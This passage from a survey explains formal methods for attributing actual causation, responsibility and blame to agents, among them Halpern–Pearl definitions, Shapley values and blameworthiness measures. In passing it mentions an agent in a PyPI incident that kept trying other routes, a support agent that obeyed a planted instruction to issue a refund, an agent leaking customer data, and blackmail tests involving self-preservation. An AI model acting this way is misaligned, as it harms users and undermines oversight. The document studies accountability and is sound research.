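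Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore rank possible worlds by normality, and count something as a cause only if the altered world that supports it is at least as normal as the actual one. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) notes that people who agree on the structure of a case can still disagree about its causes because they rank the worlds differently. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) accepts that this makes actual causation partly subjective, but treats the causal model as the objective part. In a dispute over an accident, each side could accept the same replay but choose the ranking that clears its client.

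### When later decisions respond to earlier ones

In most of these examples, the people don't react to each other. But an agent's later decisions usually depend on its earlier ones and on what other agents do. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that both the but-for test and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition handle this dependence badly, and give a counterexample to each.

The counterexample to the but-for test involves a poisoner who has two chances to poison a victim's water. His policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If he had held back the first time, he would have poisoned the water the second time, so the first poisoning alone isn't a but-for cause. To save the victim, the analyst must make him hold back both times, so the but-for cause is the first poisoning together with the later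 decision to leave the water alone.

Triantafyllou and colleagues object that leaving the water alone didn't help to kill anyone. The decision that has to change is one the poisoner would have made in a different situation. They want to treat it as a contingency instead, as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition does. If the second decision is held at "leave it alone" and the first poisoning is removed, the victim lives, so the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

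Software agents can behave like the poisoner. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept trying other routes, so any one of its attempts would probably fail the but-for test.

In the example against Halpern and Pearl, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under both definitions, the poisoning is a cause, since poison in the water would have done nothing. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice of the water is also a cause, because the victim would have lived if the poison had stayed in the wine and the antidote had been put there instead.

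But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues find it counterintuitive to call the bodyguard's choice a cause when the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

They turn the two objections into properties that a definition should have. Both properties use an agent's *information state*, which is whatever the agent's policy takes into account when making a decision.

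- **Counterfactual eligibility:** A decision can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state in the altered run.
- **Actual cause-witness minimality:** No smaller selection from the cause and its contingency may also form a cause with its contingency.

The but-for verdict on the poisoner violates eligibility because he would have found the water clean, not poisoned, at his second chance. The Halpern–Pearl verdict on the bodyguard violates minimality because it pairs the bodyguard's choice with the assassin's as a contingency, when the assassin's choice is already a cause without the bodyguard's.

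Their own definition splits a minimal but-for set in two. The decisions whose information state stays the same in the altered run form the actual cause, and the rest form the contingency.

| Example | But-for | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | First poisoning together with the later decision to hold back | First poisoning | First poisoning |
| Bodyguard | Assassin's choice of the wine | Assassin's choice, and separately the bodyguard's | Assassin's choice of the wine |

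Language-model agents usually see their whole transcript, so changing one action changes what the agent sees at every later decision. If a single agent that sees its whole transcript makes every decision in a run, only the earliest decision in a but-for set can keep its information state. Under the definition, every actual cause in that run therefore contains exactly one decision.

Suppose such an agent emails a customer's data to a stranger twice, and would have sent the second email whether or not it had sent the first. Either email is enough for the leak, so the minimal but-for set contains both. The definition makes the first email the cause and the second a contingency, only because omitting the first would have changed the transcript before the second. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition treats both emails as parts of one cause. An analyst could avoid the unequal treatment by limiting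 the information state to what affects the decision, but that is hard to determine for a language model.

### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how often this matters in a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the top card of a shuffled deck becomes the prize, each player plays a card, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize card's value. Two teammates, called the agents, followed fixed rules, such as matching the prize where possible. Their opponents chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, Triantafyllou and colleagues collected 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for the decisions that caused each failure.

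The outcome of even a short game can have many causes. In one five-card game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, every player matched every prize, and nobody scored. Under their definition, this outcome had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative and a contingency. For example, one agent could have won the game for its team by playing its 1 or its 2 in the first round and saving its 5.

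In games with six cards each, where the two agents made 12 decisions in all, they found these violations in at least half of the games:

| Property broken | But-for | Modified Halpern–Pearl |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility: decisions wrongly treated as part of a cause | 3 or more of 12 | 2 or more of 12 |
| Minimality: causes that aren't minimal | None | 4 or more |

Most of these games had at least 13 actual causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition. Many of the definition's minimality violations came from contingencies that held more decisions fixed than necessary. Trimming the contingencies substantially reduced the number of violations but didn't eliminate them.

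Triantafyllou and colleagues then corrected the lists of causes and recalculated each agent's degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1. In the worst game under each formula for responsibility, the two agents' degrees changed by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on the formula, out of a possible 200%. These worst cases show how unfair an assignment could become, not how unfair it usually is. Under Chockler and Halpern's standard formula, correcting for minimality changed the agents' responsibility in only one of the 250 games, although that formula was the most sensitive to errors in eligibility.

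The violation counts can't show which definition is right, because Triantafyllou and colleagues wrote the two properties and then built a definition that satisfies them, so it was bound to score perfectly. The experiment does show that the choice of definition often changes the list of causes, even when everyone agrees on the rules of the game and the noise.

### Whether the intuitions hold up

The case for the new definition therefore depends on the stories of the poisoner and the bodyguard. Triantafyllou and colleagues report their own reactions to them and didn't survey anyone else. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, cite experimental evidence that people use counterfactuals to judge causes, but that evidence supports all three definitions about equally.

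The judgment about the poisoner seems safe, since it is hard to imagine anyone listing his later restraint among the causes of death. Halpern's definition gives the same result, so the judgment isn't an objection to it.

The bodyguard case is more doubtful, because lack of control over the outcome can't be enough to rule out a cause. In a story that Beckers takes from Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died whatever the trainee did, so the trainee had no control over the outcome either. But he plainly caused the death, and the new definition counts him as a cause. The definition treats the bodyguard differently because of the minimality property, and "no control" doesn't explain why minimality should matter.

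Halpern could also reply that a cause needn't be to blame. Anyone explaining why the poison was in the wine would have to mention that the antidote was in the water, even though the bodyguard presumably deserves no criticism.

Ranking worlds by normality doesn't easily separate the assassin's choice from the bodyguard's as a cause of the death. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a ranking in which it is abnormal for the assassin to poison a drink that contains the antidote. This rules out both choices as causes, because both verdicts rely on a world where the poison and the antidote are in the same drink, and so it leaves the death without a cause. A ranking that treats a failed murder as more normal than a successful one would restore the assassin's choice as a cause, but it would also restore the bodyguard's.

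The new definition has a similar difficulty with a case that Triantafyllou and colleagues use to introduce their work. An assassin poisons a cup of coffee only because a bodyguard has already put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Under every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, holding the poison fixed makes the antidote a cause of survival. Halpern agrees that this result is unreasonable and that avoiding it requires a normality ranking.

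But the equations have the same form as those for the poisoner and the trainee. In all three cases, the outcome occurs if A or B does, B occurs only if A doesn't, and A occurred. The agent who moves second also always sees what happened first, so information states don't distinguish the cases. Under the new definition, the antidote is therefore also a cause, unless the analyst adds a normality ranking, which Triantafyllou and colleagues allow.

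Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition of actual causation is right, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), researchers have not found a universal definition, and some now argue for using several. An investigator can reasonably use several too, as long as they state which definition each claim relies on.

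### The cost of finding causes

A but-for test of one decision requires replaying the trajectory once for each alternative action. The Halpern–Pearl definition also requires searching through the sets of variables that could be held fixed. With 30 other variables, there are 2³⁰ such sets, or about a billion.

Halpern proves that checking whether a single decision is a cause under the modified definition is *NP-complete*. A proposed contingency is quick to check, but no known method always finds one in time polynomial in the model's size. The earlier versions are harder because they also require the outcome to persist under many partial combinations of changes. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) show this for the 2005 version in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*.

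Checking for actual causes is easier in some restricted models. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that the modified definition takes only polynomial time to check in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to bring down a system, while checking the 2001 and 2005 definitions remains NP-complete. Standard fault trees combine failures using only "and" and "or", so they cannot represent a policy such as "poison the water unless it is already poisoned".

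For sequences of decisions, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces the exhaustive search with a guided one called RA-MCTS. It builds a set of changes one at a time, choosing a time step, an agent and an alternative action for each. After each change, it either tests the set or adds another change. Once a set changes the outcome, the search skips every larger set that contains it, since those can't be minimal. It searches more in branches that have already produced high degrees of responsibility or brought the losing team closer to winning.

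They tested it on Goofspiel and on simplified versions of Euchre and Spades, limiting causes and contingencies to four decisions in total. With ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. A complete search could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because an exhaustive search often finds the right answer long before it finishes. When a brute-force search of the same tree stopped as soon as it found the answer, RA-MCTS needed about a fifth as many steps in one setting and at least 30% fewer in four others. Simulating a card game also takes far less computation than running a language model. For an agent that takes 64 turns per task, 420,000 steps would be about 6,600 complete runs.

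More searching cannot make up for missing information about the noise. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic hid the chance events, they drew ten possible versions of the noise for each game and averaged the results. In more than 75% of the runs, the estimated degrees of responsibility came within 0.25 of the true values. Many estimates never became exact, even with enough steps to solve most of the sampled versions.

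### Reading causes from the order of actions

To find causes, another group of researchers replaces structural equations with the *situation calculus*, a logic for specifying when each action is possible and what it changes. According to Karimian (2025) in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, their main reasons are that structural equations are limited in what they can express and mishandle some examples.

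In this approach, the *primary cause* of an outcome is the action that made the outcome true, provided it stayed true to the end of the run. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made the primary cause possible or created the conditions for its effect. This handles preemption through timing. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's throw is the primary cause if her rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives.

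Khan and colleagues illustrate the approach with a power plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired, and then fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being out of order at the end. The repair is an indirect cause, because the system could not fail again until it was repaired. The first failure is also an indirect cause, because it made the repair possible. Radiation measurements taken along the way are not causes. Counting a repair as a cause of a breakdown is strange, especially since the system would still have been out of order without it.

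For the courier, taking the bridge would be the primary cause of the failed delivery. Waiting would be an indirect cause because it got the robot to the fork. The investigator doesn't need to know whether the tunnel was open, but the causes identified include a decision that made no difference to the outcome.

Khan and colleagues also give a counterfactual definition of a primary cause. If the analyst removes the primary cause from the run, along with any actions it preempted, the outcome no longer follows. They prove that this definition identifies the same actions as their definition based on the order of events.

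Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, extend the approach to agents that act at the same time. They also distinguish causing an outcome from being able to prevent it. In their example, two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have stepped in does nothing. One of the killers would have served the drink if the waiter hadn't.

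| Who | Caused the attempted murder | Could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No |
| The guard | No | Yes |

In this approach, doing nothing is never a cause, so the guard isn't one. Under the but-for test, the guard's inaction is a cause because stepping in would have stopped the attempt. The waiter is a cause despite having no control over the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same combination counterintuitive in the bodyguard's case.

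The support for these accounts consists of proofs and small worked examples. To apply one of these accounts, an investigator must write down the preconditions and effects of every action the agent could take. That is feasible for a delivery robot with four possible actions, but much harder for an agent with a web browser and a command line.

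## Dividing responsibility among several decisions

When several decisions cause a failure, an investigator usually wants to know how much each one contributed. A company might want to fix the worst decision first, or two suppliers might have to split a loss. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this, but the formulas can give very different answers for the same run, partly because they don't all divide up the same quantity.

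### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, starts with an election between Mr. B and Mr. G. If Mr. B wins 6–5, every vote for him is critical, because changing any one of them would change the winner. If he wins 11–0, no single vote is critical. But each would become critical if five other voters switched sides, so it seems natural to hold each voter somewhat responsible, though less than in the 6–5 election.

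Their *degree of responsibility* is 0 for a decision that isn't a cause. For a cause, it is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the decision critical. Each winning voter has a degree of 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. In a 1001–0 election, it would be 1/501.

The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second. They don't have to add up to 1, because each one measures how close a single decision came to settling the outcome by itself, not its share of a fixed total. When the customer-support agent obeyed the planted instruction, its decision to refund and its call to the refund tool each had a degree of 1, since changing either would have stopped the payment. If an insurer treated these degrees as percentages of the loss, it would charge for the full loss twice.

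The measure works better as a test of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern point out that if three parts of a system each have a degree of 1/3 for a good result, the system can survive the failure of any two. An engineer could apply this to the checks on an agent's payments, where a degree of 1 means that a check has no backup.

Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, both support Mr. B, and either may split their votes. The voter with 3 votes has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change (the other voter splitting 4–4) makes those 3 votes critical. The degree would still be 1/2 if that voter had one vote and the other had 1,000.

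One alternative he suggests is to count how many different changes would make a decision critical. The larger voter could have cast the 8 votes in eight other ways, three of which would make the smaller voter critical, which gives 3/8. He cites some evidence that people judge responsibility by the number of changes needed, and later work suggesting that they also consider how many ways a decision could become critical.

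### An agent that would have tried again

In their 2022 work on actual causes, Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt the formula to agents that make several decisions. They divide the number of the agent's decisions in a cause by the total number of decisions in the cause and its contingency. If there are several causes, the agent's responsibility is the highest of these values.

This version has a flaw, which they illustrate with the poisoner who has two chances. If he had planned to act only at the first chance, the first poisoning would be the whole cause and his degree would be 1. But he was also ready to poison the water at the second chance, so the analyst must hold that decision fixed as a contingency, which raises the denominator to 2 and lowers his degree to 1/2. Likewise, a poisoner ready to try ten times would have a degree of 1/10, even though his persistence makes him more dangerous.

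Their correction leaves the agent's own decisions out of the contingency count, so the poisoner's degree is 1 either way. (Chockler and Halpern's original formula also gives 1. It counts only changes to what happened, and the poisoner did in fact leave the water alone the second time.)

The correction doesn't cover accomplices. If a second poisoner had been standing by, the contingency would involve someone else's action, and the first poisoner's degree of responsibility would still be 1/2. Anyone applying the formula to a team of software agents therefore needs to know whether one operator runs them all, because a backup agent lowers the acting agent's degree.

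Triantafyllou and colleagues also replace the highest value with a weighted average over all the causes and contingencies, which can reverse the result. In the five-card game with 19 combinations, one agent could have won for its team by changing a single card, so it gets 1 under the highest-value rule and its teammate gets 1/2. With equal weights on the 19 combinations, the corrected formula gives the first agent about 0.3 and the teammate about 0.6, because more than half of the combinations involve the teammate's opening card. The theory doesn't specify the weights, so the analyst has to choose them.

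### Failures that need two errors

Suppose an agent overpays a customer because it misreads an amount and then skips the check that would have caught the mistake. Either error alone would have been harmless. If an investigator resamples either step, the agent repeats the error there 30% of the time.

| Errors kept from the run | Chance of overpaying |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| The misreading only | 30% |
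| The skipped check only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

If the investigator keeps the skipped check and redraws the misreading, the chance of overpaying falls from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing the skipped check and keeping the misreading has the same effect. The two effects add up to 1.4, more than the 0.91 difference between keeping both errors and redrawing both.

The investigator could instead redraw the other step when measuring each step's effect. Keeping only the misreading raises the chance of the outcome from 9% to 30%, an effect of 0.21, and keeping only the skipped check does the same. These effects add up to 0.42, less than half of the total. Shah describes the extreme case, in which the first method's effects add up to about 2 and the second's to about 0. This happens when the agent almost never repeats either error.

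The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, averages over these possibilities. The analyst adds the decisions one at a time in every possible order and averages what each decision contributes when it is added. The misreading contributes 0.21 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, so its share is 0.455. The skipped check gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91.

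For n decisions, the share of decision i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of the other decisions and |S| is the number of decisions in it. Here v(S) is the chance of failure when the decisions in S stay as recorded and the agent redraws the rest. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the decisions in S come before i.

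The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties, or *axioms*:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total effect.
- **Symmetry:** two decisions that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a decision that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the outcome is the sum of two losses, each decision's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

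Shah tested an estimate of the Shapley value on an artificial failure that needed two errors and included a third step that had no effect. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The total was 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91.

Value drops also add up to 0.91 in the overpayment example, but they divide it differently. The agent's chance of avoiding the overpayment is 0.91 at the start, 0.70 after the misreading and 0 after the skipped check, so the drops are 0.21 and 0.70. These are the errors' contributions only in the order in which they happened. Someone who thinks the last chance to prevent harm matters most will prefer value drops, while someone who thinks two equally necessary errors deserve equal shares will prefer the Shapley value.

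The Shapley value takes far more computation. The decisions in a 64-decision run can form about 18 quintillion sets, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders. The tool reruns a set each time it comes up, because reusing a stored result would make the confidence intervals misleadingly narrow.

### Shapley values for a single run

Shah's method redraws chance events along with decisions, so it measures what usually happens. Li and colleagues instead calculate *counterfactual Shapley values*, which preserve some of the luck of the recorded run. For each set of decisions, they let a baseline policy choose in place of the agent and subtract the new outcome from the actual one. They then use the Shapley formula to divide the total among the decisions, with positive shares counting as credit and negative shares as blame.

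Their replay repeats the recorded result, including its noise, if the agent takes the same action in the same state as in the recorded run. If the state or the action differs, the simulator draws a new result. If the agent reaches a state that isn't in the recorded run, it also chooses again from its policy.

They propose four criteria for assigning credit:

- **Causal admissibility:** a decision that isn't a cause gets zero credit.
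- **Causal power:** a decision that is a cause gets some credit or blame.
- **Causal normality:** for the same effect, a decision gets more credit when the alternatives behind the comparison are more probable.
- **Effect scaling:** against the same baseline, a decision with a larger effect gets more credit.

Li and colleagues judge earlier methods by these criteria:

| Method | Admissibility | Power | Normality | Scaling |
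|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward (later actions get more) | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Direct advantage estimation (Pan and Schölkopf) | Partly | No | No | No |
| RUDDER (change in predicted final reward) | No | Partly | No | No |
| Hindsight credit assignment (how likely the action looks afterwards) | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| CoCoA (how far the action raised the chance of the reward) | Yes | No | Partly | No |
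| Quantile credit assignment, with exact values | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is too favorable. Suppose an agent always saves and reads its files in format A, while the baseline policy always uses format B. Changing either decision alone makes the task fail, but changing both does no harm. Each decision therefore adds 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both get zero responsibility, although each was critical. The proof of causal power relies on the sum being nonzero whenever at least one of its terms is, which is false when terms cancel, as they do here.

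Their task in which the final action decides the result on a skill branch, and a coin toss decides it on a luck branch, also looks different when there is only one run to explain. Take a version with two decisions, each a random choice between two options, and with the coin toss before the final action. With the agent's own random conduct as the baseline, the formula gives these shares:

| Run | Choice of branch | Final action |
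|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, win | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| Luck branch, win | +0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, loss | −0.25 | 0 |

The final action correctly gets no credit on the luck branch. Li and colleagues report that only their method, of those they examined, gives the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. It does so on average, because the credit for lucky wins cancels the blame for unlucky losses. But in a single lucky win, choosing the luck branch gets twice as much credit as choosing the skill branch gets in a skilful win.

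The noise rule can also give credit to an irrelevant action. If the coin toss came after the final action, the simulator would toss again whenever that action changed, and the final action would get a share of about 0.19 in a lucky win.

### The courier's shares

In the courier's failed run, the robot waited, took the bridge and found it closed. The outcome was 0, so the contribution of any set of decisions is the negative of the probability of delivery when the baseline policy makes those decisions instead. Under the independent-noise rule, the bridge stays closed, and the tunnel is open with probability 0.8.

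| Decisions replaced | Delivery chance, usual conduct | Delivery chance, random conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing only | 0 | 0 |
| Fork only | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 |

Replacing only the decision at the crossing never helps, because a robot that reaches the fork still takes the closed bridge. The 0.55 is the chance that a random choice at the crossing gets the robot to the fork (0.5 from waiting, plus 0.5 × 0.1 from going at once).

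The robot always waits at the crossing, so compared with its usual conduct, waiting adds nothing in either order and scores 0. The bridge scores −0.20.

Against random conduct, the calculation has two steps:

- **Waiting:** it adds 0 if the analyst replaces it first and −0.22 − (−0.40) = +0.18 if second. The average is **+0.09**.
- **The bridge:** it adds −0.40 if the analyst replaces it first and −0.22 − 0 = −0.22 if second. The average is **−0.31**.

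Waiting gets credit even though the run failed, because a robot that chose randomly at the crossing would have crashed 45% of the time before it could try the tunnel. The bridge gets blame even though its advantage was +0.025. It was the better choice on average, but on this trip it turned out worse than the tunnel probably would have.

Other baselines would change the shares again. If the instructions told the robot to wait and then take the bridge, both decisions would score 0 against the required conduct. Compared with a robot that always waits and takes the tunnel, the decision to take the bridge would score −0.80. The blame for that decision can therefore range from 0 to 0.80 depending on the baseline, so readers can't interpret a share unless the report states which baseline it used.

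The shares also depend on the noise rule. If a flood had closed both routes, every share would be 0. If a single repair crew can close only one route at a time, the tunnel was certainly open, and the bridge scores −0.25 against usual conduct. Li and colleagues defend independent noise by arguing that any decision process has an equivalent model with independent noise and the same best policy. This equivalence is enough for training an agent, but an investigator needs to know how the closures on this trip were related.

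### How an effect reaches the outcome

An early decision can affect the outcome by changing what agents do later or by changing the world directly. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these two routes in the simulated sepsis case, where overriding the AI assistant at step 10 and giving vasopressors would have raised the chance of success from 0 to 82%. Their calculation amounts to making the change in two stages:

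1. Keep the original treatment at step 10, but replace every later decision with the one that the clinician or the AI would have made after vasopressors. The chance of success rises to about 37.4%.
2. Change the treatment at step 10 as well. The chance rises to about 82%.

Of the total effect, 37.4 points (45.6%) come through later decisions and 44.6 points (54.4%) come through the patient's state.

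The split depends on the order of the stages. An analyst could change the treatment first and keep the later decisions as they were, as Mahale does to measure a direct effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example in which this direct effect and the effect through later decisions don't add up to the total effect. The first stage is also artificial, because the clinician and the AI treat one patient as if responding to another patient's condition.

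They then use the Shapley value to divide the 37.4 points between the clinician and the AI. They divide the other part among the patient's states according to how much the chance events at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. This measures information, which isn't quite the same as causal contribution. A state that always passed on the effect in the same way would get no share, because there would be no uncertainty at that state to reduce.

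All of these figures rely on assumptions about noise that the data can't confirm. The noise terms must be independent and meet a monotonicity condition that makes the counterfactuals unique.

### Dividing responsibility among agents

When several agents contribute to an outcome, their shares can also depend on what each could have known or prevented. Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, model the agents as players in a game, with chance as an extra player. They define three ways in which a group can be responsible for a bad outcome:

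- **Forward:** before play begins, the group has a strategy that guarantees it will avoid the outcome.
- **Strategic backward:** at some point in the actual run, the group could have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
- **Causal backward:** a different strategy would have avoided the outcome with the other players' strategies and the run's chance events held fixed, even if the group couldn't have known it.

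Only the smallest responsible groups count. Each player's share is its Shapley value in a game where a set of players has the value 1 if it contains one of these groups and 0 otherwise.

The courier has no forward or strategic responsibility, since neither route was certain to be open. If the game fixes the state of both routes at the start and the tunnel was open, the robot has all the causal responsibility.

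For Suzy and Billy, this approach gives a different answer from the Halpern–Pearl definition, which counts only Suzy's throw as a cause. Neither child could have saved the bottle alone, but together they could, so each gets a share of 1/2. Baier and colleagues defend the equal split by replacing the children with two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time. They argue that we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. The example supports equal moral responsibility, but someone could accept that and still believe only one bullet caused the death.

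*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adds probabilities. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. The first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 if it had braked, and the second with probability 0.6.

They keep the strategies of the cars in a set and assume that every other car does its best to prevent the crash:

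| Cars that keep their strategy of not braking | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The Shapley shares are

- first car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because even the best driving would have left that much risk. The first car gets the larger share because it had a better chance of stopping.

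The baseline here is the best the agents could have done. The courier's chance of failure is 12.5% under its policy and 10% under the best policy, so its responsibility is 0.025. This figure would be the same after a successful delivery, because Mu and Najib assess the agents' strategies rather than the events of a particular run.

Their method also has a weakness similar to the one in the poisoner example. If the first car had brakes that failed 90% of the time, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.08, because braking would hardly have helped. The model treats the quality of the brakes as a fact about the car, so the manufacturer's decision to fit bad ones gets no share.

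## From causal contribution to fault

At the fork, the courier robot took the bridge, which was more likely to be open than the tunnel. If the tunnel was open on that trip, taking the bridge caused the failed delivery, but it is hard to say what the robot did wrong.

Suppose the robot had crossed the road without waiting, found a gap in the traffic and then met the same closed bridge. Crossing without waiting was reckless, since it ends in a crash nine times out of ten. But it didn't cause this failure, because a robot that waited would have met the closed bridge too. To find fault, an investigator also needs to establish what the agent knew or what a rule required of it.

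### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility it should expect before it acts. The analyst lists the situations that the agent considers possible, calculates the action's degree of responsibility in each, and averages the results, weighted by probability.

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. The marksmen know that one rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, but not which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks would have no blame even if he fired the fatal shot.

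Judging blame by what the agent knew seems to reward ignorance, so the analyst can instead use what the agent should have known. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor knew, but high given what the doctor would have learned from the medical literature and a blood pressure test. Chockler and Halpern add that legal theorists have also considered what a person knew after the event.

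The courier expects the bridge to be closed and the tunnel open on 8% of trips, so its blame for taking the bridge is 0.08. If it had an unread closure notice in its inbox, its blame would be 0.8 given what it should have known, because the tunnel would still have been open 80% of the time.

### What else the agent could have done

It is odd to give the robot any blame for taking the better route. The reason is that the definition deliberately leaves out the risks of the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action with each alternative:

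δ = max(0, P(outcome if the agent takes the action) − P(outcome if it takes the alternative)).

The *degree of blameworthiness* is the largest δ over all the alternatives, after a discount for cost. Taking the bridge scores 0 because the tunnel was riskier. Going at once scores 0.9125 − 0.125 = 0.7875, whether or not the robot gets across. Before the discount, the degree equals the best Q value in the state minus the Q value of the chosen action.

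The two measures also differ in what the analyst has to assume about the closures:

| How the closures are related | Blame: bridge | Blame: tunnel | Blameworthiness: bridge | Blameworthiness: tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated repairs | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A flood that closes the bridge also closes the tunnel | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| One crew closes one route at a time | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

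Blameworthiness stays the same because it depends only on the overall chance of failure on each route. An investigator can estimate this chance by restarting the agent many times, without knowing how the closures are related.

The discount for cost covers cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The analyst multiplies δ by (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N, where a larger N gives cost less weight. If skipping a check raises the chance of an overpayment by 0.5 and the check costs 2 units, blameworthiness is 0.4 with N = 10 and 0.25 with N = 4. The theory doesn't fix N. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018), which applies the definition to models learned from data, also lets N vary with the scenario. For a software agent, the cost of a check usually falls on the company that runs it. If that company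 also chose N, it could set a low value to reduce the blame for skipping checks to save itself money.

Blame is harder to assign in groups. If every fisherman on a lake rightly expects the others to overfish, no single fisherman's restraint would save the stock, so each one's blameworthiness is low, even though the group's is close to 1. The same could happen with a team of software agents if each one skipped a review because the others were going to approve the payment anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame according to degree of responsibility, but leave the details open.

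### Whether the agent meant it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness without reference to intention, which they define separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one doesn't intend that person's death, because they would have diverted the trolley even if the side track had been empty.

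In a variant, the side track loops back and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. In this case, the agent intends to hit the person. Whether it also intends the death depends on whether the model has separate variables for the collision and the death.

The definition assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but nobody can read a utility function off a language model. An investigator could still test for a suspected goal by rerunning the agent in a situation where the action no longer achieves it. If the refund agent believes that the customer already has the money and issues the refund anyway, getting money to the customer probably wasn't its aim. The result is probably better evidence than the agent's stated reasons, since statements about self-preservation had little effect in Macar and colleagues' blackmail tests.

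The knowledge condition applies to software more easily. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) holds an agent responsible for an outcome only if it controlled the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He considers current AI systems to be in control of any action that results from the program running correctly. The courier fails the last condition because no other choice had a lower chance of failure.

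The courier's beliefs are probabilities that an engineer can look up in a table. A language-model agent has no such table, but its transcript shows what information it received, so it is usually easier to judge whether the agent should have known something than whether it did know.

Beckers treats responsibility in this sense as weaker than blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws the same distinction for human judgments, noting that mitigating information can reduce blame while responsibility remains.

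### Judging an agent by its duties

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, avoid the question of belief by judging each party against written duties. Their system, also called Audita, audits teams of language models, robots and human supervisors in five steps:

1. **Record.** Every message carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect it is supposed to have. The system seals messages in batches so that anyone can detect later changes.
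2. **Gate.** After an incident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
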